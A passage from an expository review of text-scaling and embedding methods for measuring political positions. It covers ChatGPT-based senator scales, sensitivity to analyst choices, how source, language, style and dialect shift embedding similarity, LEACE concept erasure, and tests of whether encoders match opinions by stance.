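The ChatGPT scale's correlation of 0.967 is therefore not impressive by itself, especially since the prompt included each senator's party. The correlations within parties, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans, are more informative. They show that the answers contained information beyond the party label. But a correlation of 0.649 means the scale accounts for only about 42% of the variance in NOMINATE among Republicans.

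Nine of the ten senators whose ranks differed most between the two measures were Republicans. Mitch McConnell ranked 38th most conservative on NOMINATE and second on the ChatGPT scale, while Chuck Grassley ranked 48th and 8th. Wu and colleagues think that public support for Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees explains much of the difference. If they are right, the ChatGPT scale partly measures loyalty to Trump among Republicans. Whether that is an error depends on whether the researcher's definition of ideology includes such loyalty.

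Wu and colleagues also compared the scale with the activists' judgments and with positions estimated from campaign donations. Among Republicans, the scale's correlation was 0.68 with the activists' judgments, 0.47 with NOMINATE and −0.36 with the donation-based positions, in each case holding the other two measures constant. The scale seems closest to a senator's reputation among people who follow politics.

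The correlations for the text-based ideal point model also cover the whole Senate. Using rank correlations to judge them avoids assumptions about how widely members are spread. If two parties of equal size do not overlap, the party label alone has a rank correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87, with the true order. A scale that separates the parties perfectly but orders members randomly within each party has a rank correlation of 0.75. The model's rank correlations with the vote-based positions were 0.73, 0.85 and 0.84 for the three sets of speeches and 0.84 for tweets. Most of these suggest that the model recovers some of the order within parties, but none exceeds the 0.87 that the party label alone could achieve.

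### Independence from topic and style

A valid measure should give similar positions to people with similar politics, even if they write about different subjects or in different styles. The text-based ideal point model accounts for topics but still sometimes fails this test. Jeff Sessions, a Republican from Alabama, had a conservative voting record, but the model placed him near the middle based on his speeches. To find out why, Vafa and colleagues calculated how much more probable each speech would be if Sessions held a different position. One of the speeches that most affected his placement attacked DACA, an Obama program for immigrants who arrived illegally as children.

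Liberal senators mention DACA much more often than conservative senators. Given the topics in that speech, the model predicted 1.04 mentions from a senator at the liberal extreme and 0.04 from one at the conservative extreme. It therefore treated Sessions's criticism of the program as evidence that he was more liberal. The model uses word counts, so it can't distinguish mentioning a policy from supporting it. The earlier statements for and against raising the minimum wage posed the same problem, since they shared most of their words.

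It's harder to say whether the model was wrong about Deb Fischer, a Republican senator from Nebraska. She was the 11th most extreme senator by her votes but only the 43rd by her tweets, mainly because she tweeted about equal pay for women. The model predicted that the most liberal senator would use the hashtag "#EqualPay" 20 times as often as the most conservative one. Fischer may have held ordinary conservative views on equal pay, in which case her score reflected the subject of her tweets rather than her position on it. But the issues a politician chooses to raise can also be part of their politics, so a method that removed all information about topic would also remove some information about their politics.

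Researchers can test for this problem by comparing the distance between texts on the same subject by people who disagree with the distance between texts on different subjects by the same person. If the second distance is much larger, the measure mostly reflects subject. They can also check whether the positions correlate with features that should not matter, such as text length.

### New behavior and human readers

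A measure of political positions should help predict what people do next. Wu and colleagues repeated their method with a question about which senator was more likely to support gun control. The resulting scale differed from the general one. Sanders, the most liberal senator overall, was in the middle of the Democrats on guns. The gun control scale predicted how senators voted on a gun safety law in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the result. It could have learned what senators had said about guns before, but the scale is meant to use such information.

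A measure should be judged by how much it improves on what researchers could already predict. When legislators mostly vote along party lines, a measure can predict almost all their votes and still add nothing to the party label. Wu and colleagues report that their scales for guns and abortion predict votes and interest-group ratings better than general ideology does, which is a harder test than predicting them at all. The scales also avoid one weakness of the ratings. The National Rifle Association gave every Democratic senator an F, so its grades don't distinguish among them.

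Human readers can check a scaling model's results by judging the texts themselves. *Validating Estimates of Latent Traits from Textual Data Using Human Judgment* (Lowe and Benoit, 2013) compares the results of a popular scaling model with systematic human judgments of the same texts. This check is useful because models like Wordfish make unrealistic assumptions about writing. For example, Wordfish treats each word as independent of the others once the text's position is known. A good statistical fit therefore doesn't show that the estimated positions measure what the researcher thinks they do. If careful readers put the texts in a different order, the researcher needs to find out why.

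The 1,110 activists in the senator study compared politicians, not particular texts. Their judgments correlated with the ChatGPT scale at 0.941 across all senators, but much of what they knew probably came from the same news coverage that ChatGPT was trained on. A better test of whether a measure recovers positions from text would be to compare it with the judgments of readers who can't see the author's name or party. Those readers may still disagree with one another, which would limit how closely any measure can match them.

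### Stability under the analyst's choices

If two reasonable researchers use the same method on the same texts and reach different conclusions, at least one of them has a measurement problem. Nanni and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Matthew Denny and Arthur Spirling that small changes to the input, such as removing punctuation or very common words, can substantially change Wordfish's results.

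Parschan (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable*, applying 17 algorithms to party manifestos, parliamentary speeches and political tweets from Germany and the United States. Parschan varied the settings that researchers usually have to choose and attempted 5,537 runs, of which 4,565 finished. The finished runs produced about 4.25 million estimates of left–right positions, which Parschan averaged by party.

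To measure sensitivity, Parschan compared the same party's scores in the same setting, such as German manifestos from one election, under different choices by the analyst. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance that comes from choices moving all the parties in the same direction, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that remains. The measure of sensitivity, called the intraclass correlation, is

$$\rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

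It was below 0.10 for 13 of the 17 algorithms. The table gives it for some of these algorithms, along with the share of runs that reversed left and right. Parschan counted a run as reversed if it placed the Greens to the right of the far-right AfD in Germany, or the Democrats to the right of the Republicans in the United States.

| Algorithm | What it uses | Sensitivity | Runs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
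| Wordscores | Reference texts | 0.00 | 24% |
| Wordfish | Word counts | 0.00 | 19% |
| Text-based ideal points | Topics and word counts | 0.34 | 54% |
| Party Embeddings | Embeddings learned for parties | 0.00 | 52% |
| SemScale | Word embeddings | 0.06 | 40% |
| Latent Semantic Scaling | Seed words for left and right | 0.19 | 51% |
| Semantic Scaling | A model trained to detect implication | 0.28 | 49% |
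| ChatGPT-style pairwise comparison | A prompted language model | 0.08 | 0% |

For methods like Wordfish and SemScale, reversals are mostly harmless, because a researcher can correct the direction by checking where one well-known party was placed. With Latent Semantic Scaling and Semantic Scaling, the analyst specifies which end is which, using lists of seed words or written statements, but these methods still reversed the scale in about half the runs.

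When Latent Semantic Scaling was applied to German manifestos, the choice of seed words strongly affected where it placed the parties. A researcher who tried only one list would not have seen this. With the German words for "left" and "right" as seeds, the method placed the AfD on the far right. Seeds from one published method for finding partisan words put the party on the far left, and seeds from another put it on the extreme right. Two other word lists moved nearly all the parties toward the center.

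Parschan concludes that the choices that mattered most were the language or embedding model, the seed words and the number of topics. The evidence about models is weaker for two of the algorithms that use language models than for Semantic Scaling, because Parschan varied only the model for those two, so no other choice could have mattered. For Semantic Scaling, Parschan varied other settings too, and changing the model could reorder the German parties and reverse the AfD's position. The three algorithms that use embeddings had sensitivities of only 0.00, 0.04 and 0.06. Correcting reversed runs raised SemScale's sensitivity from 0.06 to 0.16, which suggests the reversals had hidden some of it.

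A method can have a low $\rho$ even if changing its settings reorders the parties. Suppose one setting places three parties at −1, 0 and 1, and another places the same parties at 1, 0 and −1. The order has reversed, but $\rho$ is zero because the average is unchanged. Parschan notes that changes in party order are part of the remaining variance. A method can also have a high $\rho$ while largely preserving the order. The text-based ideal point model had one of the highest sensitivities, but changing its number of topics left the order of the German parties largely intact.

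Parschan reports that changing how common a word had to be for Wordfish to include it had almost no effect on the German parties' positions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Denny and Spirling, because the two studies varied different preprocessing steps. Parschan's result doesn't show what would happen if the researcher removed punctuation or common words.

A method can give the same answer under every setting and still measure the wrong thing, as a program that scored each manifesto by its length would. Parschan also notes that some sensitivity is desirable, because the analyst uses seed words to specify what to measure, so changing them should change the result. Because Parschan averaged the scores by party, the experiment can't show whether any of the 17 algorithms ranks members of the same party correctly.

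## How topic, source, language, style and dialect enter the distance

A scaling method like Wordfish follows the largest systematic difference between texts, whatever it is. Cosine similarity combines all the differences, but a large one can still outweigh the rest. For example, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, clustered embeddings of US congressional bill summaries together with those of senators' tweets. Some clusters consisted mostly of bill summaries or mostly of tweets, rather than grouping the two by subject.

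### What goes into a similarity score

To show how this happens, Fan and colleagues write the embedding $x$ of a text as a sum of four parts:

$$x=B_z z+B_c c+B_u u+\varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the content the researcher wants to compare, $c$ is labeled nuisance variation, such as source or language, $u$ is unlabeled nuisance variation, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Each matrix $B$ determines how strongly and in which directions its part moves the embedding. The model assumes that the parts have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

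If embeddings have length 1, their cosine is simply their dot product. Multiplying out the dot product of two texts gives

$$x_0^\top x_1=z_0^\top B_z^\top B_z z_1+c_0^\top B_c^\top B_c c_1+u_0^\top B_u^\top B_u u_1+\text{cross terms}+\text{noise}$$

Only the first term compares the content of the two texts. The second raises the score of two texts from the same source and lowers it for texts from different sources. The third does the same for anything the researcher has no record of, such as an unreported change in collection method. Cross terms like $z_0^\top B_z^\top B_c c_1$ compare the content of one text with the source of the other. They are zero if content and source move the embedding in perpendicular directions. Otherwise, a text about farming might score as similar to newspaper articles, whatever their topic.

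Suppose content and source can each be +1 or −1, their directions are at right angles, and source moves the embedding twice as far as content. The dot product is then $z_0z_1+4c_0c_1$, because the factor of two enters once for each text. Dividing by the squared length of the embeddings, which is 5, gives the cosine:

| Pair of texts | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same content, same source | 1 |
| Different content, same source | 0.6 |
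| Same content, different source | −0.6 |
| Different content, different source | −1 |

A search for the texts closest to a given one would return everything from the same source before anything from the other.

The researcher decides what counts as content in the formula. Fan and colleagues usually treat topic as content, but someone measuring political disagreement would treat the position a text takes as content and topic as part of the nuisance. Topic is likely to be a large part of the nuisance, since encoders learn mostly from pairs of texts that share a topic.

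### How much source and language matter

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of source using newspaper articles, bill summaries and presidential executive orders from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts political texts into 21 policy topics. They embedded the texts with ten encoders, grouped them into 21 clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched the topics. They then removed source information from the embeddings and repeated the test. The table shows three encoders' purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster.

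| Encoder | Bills and newspapers, before | After | All three sources, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIST-small | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

After the correction for source, purity (the share of texts that belong to their cluster's main topic) rose for all ten encoders and every combination of sources, although one encoder gained only 0.001 on executive orders and newspapers. Source differences were clearly making it harder to group texts by topic. But even the best corrected result left nearly half the texts outside their cluster's main topic, so source was far from the only problem.

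Language had an even larger effect. Fan and colleagues took matching German, French and Italian summaries of cases from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. They pooled the summaries in two languages at a time and checked how often the closest text to a summary was its counterpart in the other language. For German and Italian, the figure for multilingual E5-large rose from 17.5% to 82.6% after they removed language from the embeddings, the largest gain on this measure for any encoder and pair of languages. For French and Italian, which are more closely related, it rose from 83.1% to 98.3%.

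They also found that the first principal component of the German and French summaries, the direction in which the embeddings vary most, separated the two languages almost exactly. Across their paired collections, removing the nuisance helped more when the first component accounted for more of the variation, with a correlation of 0.79.

The correction did not always help. For English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful each, removing the outlet's effect did not improve the matching of stories. Political researchers who compare media outlets could easily face the same problem. The method also needs a label for every text, so it can't remove a difference that nobody has recorded.

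None of these tests involved stance. Putting articles for and against a carbon tax in the same cluster raises purity. Removing source also makes topic a larger share of the remaining variation, so a researcher could get much better clusters and still be unable to tell who disagrees with whom.

### How LEACE removes a labeled difference

The correction is called LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed it to remove a labeled property from embeddings while changing them as little as possible. It finds the transformation $r$ that solves

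$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(x),c)=0$$

where $r$ can stretch, rotate, project or shift the embeddings but not bend the space. The constraint says that no coordinate of the adjusted embeddings has any linear association with the label. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is the same as requiring every labeled group to have the same average embedding. Once that holds, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a rule that ignores the embedding and gives the same answer for every text.

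The calculation has three steps:

- Subtract the overall average embedding $\mu$ and rescale the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. The matrix $W$ does the rescaling.
- Find the directions in the rescaled space that covary with the label. With two sources there is only one, the line through the two sources' averages. The matrix $P$ picks out the part of each embedding that lies along these directions.
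- Reverse the rescaling, using $W^+$, and subtract that part from the original embedding.

Put together, this is

$$r(x)=x-W^+PW(x-\mu)$$

Older methods used an orthogonal projection to remove the unwanted direction from the embeddings, without rescaling. This can also equalize the averages, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings.

Groups with the same average can still differ in other ways. Suppose all tweets lie at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and all bills at (0, 1) or (0, −1), in equal numbers. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but you can still tell a tweet from a bill by checking which coordinate is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that neural networks may still recover a property after LEACE has been used to remove it. So source can still affect the distances after LEACE.

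### When the nuisance is correlated with ideology

LEACE is riskier for political texts because the model's assumption that content and nuisance are uncorrelated is often false. For example, left-wing writers tend to work for left-wing outlets. Fan and colleagues warn that in such cases the correction can also alter the content they want to keep.

Take two outlets of equal size. At one, 90% of the writers are on the left, and at the other, 90% are on the right. If we code both ideology and outlet as −1 for left and +1 for right, they have a correlation of 0.8. Now imagine an ideal encoder that records a writer's ideology $z$ in one coordinate and the outlet $c$ in another. Asked to remove the outlet, LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero, but it also changes the first from $z$ to $z-0.8c$:

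| Writer | Outlet | Ideology before | Ideology after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Left-wing | −1 | −0.2 |
| Right-wing | Left-wing | 1 | 1.8 |
| Left-wing | Right-wing | −1 | −1.8 |
| Right-wing | Right-wing | 1 | 0.2 |

The adjustment reduces the distance between typical writers from the two outlets from 2 to 0.4. The writers at each outlet who disagree with most of their colleagues are now 3.6 apart, so they look like the extremists. Across all the writers, the adjusted coordinate correlates with true ideology at only 0.6, although the encoder had recorded ideology perfectly.

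This happens because LEACE has to give both outlets the same average, even though their averages really are different. Writers at the same outlet stay exactly as far apart as before, so the adjusted embeddings would still be fine for comparing them, but comparisons across outlets would be badly misleading. The same applies to any style or dialect that is more common on one side of politics.

A researcher can't tell from the embeddings alone how much of the gap between two outlets is house style and how much is politics. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a variant of the method called SPLINCE removes the linear information about the nuisance while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and a second label. That label could be ideology, but the researcher would already need to know the positions behind some of the texts, and could no longer use those positions as an independent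 check on the result.

### Style

Bills and tweets differ in length, format and vocabulary as well as style, so the experiments on source don't show how much style matters by itself. Icard, Zve and colleagues tried to vary style and topic separately in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025). They took 73 texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many subjects in a single ironic style. GPT-4o then rewrote the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's styles. This gave them every combination of one or many topics with one or many styles, in French and English.

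One study used 12 encoders to measure how widely each set of texts spread around its center. The texts with many topics and one style spread more widely than the texts with one topic and many styles for nine of the encoders in French and 11 in English. Style had a less consistent effect. Rewriting the news items in many styles increased their spread with every encoder, but for the English bus stories, six encoders showed significantly more spread among the texts in a single style.

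The experiment is small, and GPT-4o may have changed some of the content along with the style. Icard and colleagues also compressed the embeddings to two dimensions before measuring distances, which can distort the distances. Still, the results suggest that topic usually moves an embedding further than style does, even when the styles are as exaggerated as Queneau's.

In a much larger study, *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested whether similar embeddings indicate similar style, using 40 models and 96 datasets that cover authorship, formality, dialect and other aspects of style. The best encoder trained for style scored 50.8 out of 100 overall, and the best general-purpose encoder scored 41.8. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which does very well on standard benchmarks, scored 34.7. BERT and its close relatives, which were not trained for similarity, beat every general-purpose encoder.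 This suggests that training encoders to match texts by meaning makes style less prominent in the embeddings, although the models also differ in other ways.

In one test, the model has to match texts to reference texts by style, such as formal with formal and informal with informal. A harder version adds a distractor that has the same topic as the references but an unrelated style. Eight of the nine general-purpose encoders got this right 5% to 6% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time with two references and three candidates, so the shared topic was drawing these encoders to the wrong text. The best style encoder scored 46%, but its training data overlapped with two of the 11 datasets.

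Topic can also make an encoder look better at style than it is. Rivera Soto and colleagues measured how often two passages by the same author were more similar than two passages by different authors, so guessing would give 50%. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 87% on the easy datasets, where topic reveals many of the answers, and 44% on the hard ones, where it doesn't. The best style encoder scored only 66% on the hard datasets.

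Source has a large effect on distance even though encoders capture style poorly, partly because differences between sources are much coarser than differences in style. A bill looks very different from a tweet, whereas two people on the same forum may differ only in their punctuation and a few favorite phrases. Training may also widen the gap between sources. Fan and colleagues point out that the texts in a training batch often come from a single source, so an encoder is rarely trained to match texts across sources, and each source can end up in its own region of the space.

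The two studies also use different standards. Fan and colleagues count source as a problem if it only blurs the topic clusters, while an encoder passes the distractor test only if style outweighs topic. Suppose style counts for a quarter as much as topic, so that the dot product is $z_0z_1+0.25c_0c_1$. Two texts with the same topic and different styles would score 0.75, and two with different topics and the same style would score −0.75, so the encoder would fail every distractor test. But style would still determine which texts on the same topic are closest.

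People who disagree about a policy usually write about the same topic, so the distance between their texts depends more on stance and style than on topic. Even a small effect of style could obscure differences in stance, because the effect of stance may be small too. The results on the hard authorship datasets suggest that an individual's style has little influence on the similarity of short passages, which makes this problem somewhat less likely. But larger differences in style, like those between a speech and a tweet, could still obscure stance.

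Results for one encoder may not apply to another. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) tested 16 encoders on texts that a language model had rewritten to change their wording, style, length or language. An encoder's robustness to one kind of change was only partly related to its robustness to the others.

### Dialect

Dialect can be hard to separate from political views because it often differs between regions, classes and ethnic groups, which may also differ politically. The cleanest test is to change a text's dialect and keep its meaning. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) did this using tweets in African American English and versions that people had rewritten in Standard American English. Yang embedded both with EmbeddingGemma, a fairly small general-purpose encoder, and compared the change in dialect with other changes to the standard version.

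| Compared with the Standard American English text | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| The same text with 5% of characters swapped | 0.96 |
| The African American English original | 0.92 |
| The same text with 15% of characters deleted | 0.84 |
| A translation into one of six other languages | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| An unrelated text | 0.41 |

Changing the dialect therefore moved a text slightly more than a few typos did and much less than translation. Yang also used a program to rewrite standard texts in five dialects, including Appalachian and Singaporean English, and the cosines were all above 0.98. The tweets are better evidence, since the program's rules may miss much of how people speak and write.

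A drop of 0.08 is about 14% of the distance between identical and unrelated texts. That is small compared with the effect of changing the topic, but a change of stance may be a fairer comparison. In the example from Blair and colleagues, replacing "legal" with "illegal" lowered the cosine by 0.13. The two drops suggest that dialect and stance could have effects of similar size, but they come from different encoders and texts, so we can't compare them directly.

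Other studies find that dialect has a weak but detectable effect on general-purpose embeddings. In STEB, the general-purpose encoders scored between 22 and 27 on dialect, compared with 57 for the best style encoder. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) plotted sentence embeddings from a model for Indian languages and found that Hindi and Odia formed clearly separate groups, while the dialects of each language overlapped with its standard form.

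Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, tested how well an ordinary encoder, multilingual E5, distinguishes dialects of Arabic. Their test set contains the same sentences in the dialects of 25 cities and in Modern Standard Arabic. They averaged the embeddings for each of the 26 varieties and assigned each new sentence to the variety with the nearest average. This was right 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. The same method did much better on Spanish, where it only had to distinguish the Spanish of Argentina from that of Spain. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false positives and missed cases, was 0.74.

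Kantharuban and colleagues also built an encoder for idiolect, an individual's way of using language, including their dialect. They collected Reddit comments from regional communities and scored each pair of sentences 3 if they came from the same comment, 2 if they came from the same author, 1 if they came from the same regional community and 0 if they came from different communities. They trained the encoder to place the sentences in higher-scoring pairs closer together. In a second stage, the encoder also learned to predict grammatical and other dialect features that a language model had marked in some of the sentences.

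A classifier trained on the new embeddings identified the Arabic variety 43% of the time. This result is not quite comparable with E5's, because E5 was tested only with the nearest-average rule. When Kantharuban and colleagues compared versions of the same sentence, the new encoder's similarity scores were highest for cities in the same country, lower for cities elsewhere in the same dialect region and lowest for cities in other regions. These scores correlated with E5's at only 0.19 for Arabic and 0.09 for Spanish. Distance can therefore track dialect quite closely if researchers train an encoder for it, but the distances in an ordinary encoder mostly reflect other things.

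A model can encode dialect even when dialect has only a weak effect on distance. Yang trained a simple linear classifier on the internal states of nine language models, and it distinguished African American English from Standard American English with at least 99% accuracy. These were chat models working on reasoning problems, not text encoders, so an encoder might retain less. Still, the result shows that dialect can shift a model's internal states very consistently, and a consistent shift does not average out when researchers combine many texts to get one person's position.

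Suppose a person's dialect moves each of their texts by 0.3 in some direction, while changes of topic scatter the texts in the same direction with a standard deviation of 1. The effect of dialect is hard to notice in a single text. In the average of 100 texts on independently chosen topics, the standard deviation due to topic falls to 0.1, so the effect of dialect is three times as large as the scatter. Averaging would reveal a consistent effect of ideology in the same way. If the two effects overlap, a difference in dialect could look like a difference in ideology.

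Very little direct evidence shows whether this happens, because none of these studies compared dialect with people's political positions. Studies of how well whole systems handle dialect don't provide that evidence either. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that rewriting requests in various dialects made AI email assistants less reliable on all three of its benchmarks, in a deliberately worst-case test. The problem persisted even when the assistant had found the right emails, so at least part of it did not come from retrieval.

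One could test this directly by rewriting political opinions in another dialect, having readers confirm that the stance had not changed, and checking whether the writers' estimated positions moved. The United States would be an obvious place to try it because Black Americans vote mostly for Democrats. On a scale based on the writing of each party's supporters, features of African American English could therefore count as signs of liberal views and place a Black conservative too far to the left. Removing dialect with LEACE would not be a safe fix, because it would give the speakers of both dialects the same average position even if their true averages differ.

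## Whether nearby statements are ones the same people endorse

People in online deliberations often write their own opinions and vote on other people's, so researchers can check directly whether someone endorses the statements near their own. Blair and colleagues did this with 11 sets of opinions and votes from 1,462 people.

Three of the sets come from surveys, two about abortion and one about how chatbots should adapt to their users. Respondents wrote their views and then rated a few AI-written statements. Three more come from Remesh, a platform where people answer an open question and vote on one another's answers. The questions were about campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. The other five are Polis conversations on subjects such as Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage.

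### What people approve of near their own words

For the Remesh and Polis data, Blair and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each person's own text and every statement that person had voted on. They sorted the results into five equal bands by similarity and calculated the approval rate in each. Approval rose with each step up in similarity for all four encoders they tried. It was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar band than in the least similar.

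Closeness therefore helps predict endorsement, but only modestly. For example, if people approved of 55% of the most distant statements, they would approve of 70% to 75% of the nearest ones.

A second test compares each person only with themselves, so people who agree with almost everything can't affect the result. Blair and colleagues formed triplets, each containing a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher, and one they rated lower. An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the text closer to the higher-rated statement. Guessing would get 50% right. The table shows the percentage of triplets that each of four encoders got right in some of the datasets, and each encoder's average over all 11.

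| Encoder | Abortion survey | Campus protests | Brexit | Canadian electoral reform | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 81.1 | 65.8 | 56.4 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 79.6 | 63.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| Voyage-4-large | 69.9 | 60.0 | 50.3 | 48.3 | 60.5 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 47.1 | 52.4 | 57.8 |

Sentence-T5-XL, a Google encoder published in 2022, had the best average of the 25 existing models in the comparison. The three Voyage 4 models, released in January 2026, were the newest and scored between 59.3% and 60.5%. The large model of the previous generation had scored 59.3%, so a year of development made little difference. Training on contradictions also helped little, as an encoder trained that way scored 59.9%, about two points more than all-mpnet-base-v2, which starts from the same language model.

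The figures for single conversations are unreliable because four of the five Polis conversations had only 19 test participants between them, including four in the one on Brexit and six in the one on Canadian electoral reform. The overall average is more reliable, since Sentence-T5-XL's score barely changes, to 65.6%, when every participant counts equally.

Some of the errors would remain with any encoder, because a short comment may reveal nothing about what its writer thinks of another statement. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 913 errors made by a retrained version of Sentence-T5-XL. It attributed about a fifth of them to participants writing too little. In a Polis conversation from Bowling Green, where comments were short, the share was 73%.

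Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 6, so closeness can also be compared with strength of agreement. The rank correlations between these ratings and Sentence-T5-XL's similarity scores were 0.44 and 0.42 for the two abortion surveys and 0.25 for the chatbot survey. The model had extra text to work with, because people had also explained their ratings of the other statements.

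Blair and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments, sorted the participants into three to ten clusters, and compared their votes on comments from inside and outside their own cluster. With Sentence-T5-XL, people approved of comments from their own cluster 5.6 percentage points more often, on average, than comments from other clusters. Random groups never produced a difference of more than half a point. The difference was largest for campus protests, at 6 to 10 points, and smallest for the right to assemble, where most people agreed with one another. The clusters therefore reflect opinion to some extent, but an organizer who used them to put people with opposing views in the same discussion would often fail.

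### When wording and stance conflict

These results don't show why closeness predicts approval. An encoder might place two texts close together because they take the same side, or because they use the same words and people on the same side tend to share words.

Researchers had raised this problem for older measures of text similarity. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* gives the example of two opinions about a US presidential debate. One says Hillary Clinton looked presidential and Donald Trump seemed manipulative, and the other swaps the names. The two opinions contain the same words, so any measure that ignores word order scores them as identical. The paper proposes comparing the sentiment each opinion expresses toward each subject it mentions. It also notes that two people on the same side can hold quite different opinions. One of its imagined Brexit supporters expects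 economic losses but thinks lower immigration is worth them, while another expects prosperity and more immigrants.

To separate the two explanations for modern encoders, Blair and colleagues built hard triplets, each consisting of a real participant's opinion and two GPT-4o rewrites of it. The first rewrite keeps nearly all the wording but reverses the stance. The second keeps the stance and values but changes the vocabulary and sentence structure. An encoder gets a hard triplet right if it places the original closer to the second rewrite than to the first.

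The instructions to GPT-4o included an example based on the opinion "Renewable energy must be prioritized above all else". In the reversed version, renewable energy is "worth considering" but should not come first. The version with the same stance begins "Fossil fuel dependence is our greatest threat" and goes on to support decisive government action. In a sample of 2,000 opinions that GPT-4o rewrote under the same instructions, word overlap with the original averaged 0.70 for the reversed versions and 0.12 for the same-stance versions, where 0 means no shared words and 1 means identical vocabulary.

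All four encoders did much worse on the 875 hard triplets than on the natural ones:

| Encoder | Natural triplets (%) | Hard triplets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |

BGE-large's score near zero is much worse than guessing, since it placed the original closer to the opinion that contradicts it in about 94% of cases. Blair and colleagues don't give a hard-triplet score for Voyage 4, so it isn't clear whether the newest models have the same weakness.

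The legal/illegal example from earlier is one of these triplets. In the original, the writer says that something should be legal and adds, "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." The reversed version changes only two words, "legal" to "illegal" and "no" to "a". The version with the same stance says that legislation must remain secular to ensure true freedom. We can compare the encoder's scores with the simple word-list cosine used earlier for the minimum-wage statements:

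| Compared with the original | Word-list cosine | Sentence-T5-XL cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite stance, nearly the same words | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Same stance, different words | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The encoder captured more than word overlap. The original and the version with the same stance share only the word "to", yet their similarity is 0.82. Unrelated sentences also score well above zero, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The reversed version was 0.05 more similar to the original, so a search for the nearest opinion would return it first.

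The example also shows a weakness of the test. The same-stance version leaves out the original's claim that "it" should be legal, so someone could accept one and reject the other. Participants never voted on the rewritten opinions, so the test assumes that they would endorse the same-stance version and reject the opposite-stance one. This assumption is safe for near-copies that flip "legal" to "illegal", but less safe for looser rewrites. For example, a person who wants renewable energy to come first may not think that fossil fuels are our greatest threat.

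### What the failure on hard triplets implies

Blair and colleagues explain the results by dividing each embedding into two perpendicular parts. One part, marked $S$, lies in the few directions that reflect people's preferences on the topic. The other, marked $\perp$, holds everything else, including wording and style. If $a$ is the participant's text, $p$ the preferred statement and $n$ the other one, and all the embeddings have length 1, then

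$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n)=a_S\cdot(p_S-n_S)+a_\perp\cdot(p_\perp-n_\perp)$$

The encoder is right when the total is positive. In natural data, both terms often favor the preferred statement, because people who agree tend to write alike. In a hard triplet, the second term favors the wrong statement, and the encoder fails if it outweighs the first.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders' success on natural data comes almost entirely from the second term, wording. The scores don't establish this. Suppose stance adds 0.05 to the total in every triplet, and wording adds an amount uniformly distributed between −0.2 and 0.2. The encoder is then right 62.5% of the time, and it beats chance only because of stance. Now suppose stance adds nothing, and wording adds an amount uniformly distributed between −0.15 and 0.25. The encoder is again right 62.5% of the time, but now it beats chance only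 because of wording. Both encoders fail on a hard triplet in which wording subtracts 0.15, so we can't use that failure to distinguish them.

The hard triplets show that a large difference in wording can outweigh a difference in stance. They also suggest that Sentence-T5-XL's embeddings reflect stance to some extent, because it got about half of these triplets right, and an encoder that followed only wording would have failed nearly all of them. The results for BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 could be explained by wording alone or by wording and stance together. A better test would use two statements that share equally many words with the original and differ only in stance.

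Even if wording had no effect, cosine similarity could still match moderates with the more extreme statements on their own side. In the spatial model of voting, people prefer the statement nearest to their own position, but the first term of the formula multiplies positions together. On a single dimension, a participant at 0.2 should prefer a statement at 0.3 to one at 0.9. But the products are 0.06 and 0.18, so the first term favors the statement at 0.9.

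### Asking for one side

Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so Blair and colleagues tested whether an instruction could make one match statements by agreement. They instructed a model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family to find statements with the same stance and underlying values. It scored 53.8% on the natural triplets, the same as with its standard instruction for web search.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, ran a larger test with three other encoders. Each query combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. They checked as many of the top results as there were arguments in the collection that fit the query, so four results if there were four arguments against the claim. They then counted how many were on the requested side, on the wrong side or about a different claim. The table gives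 the results for 71 claims before any retraining.

| Encoder | Requested side (%) | Wrong side (%) | Different claim (%) |
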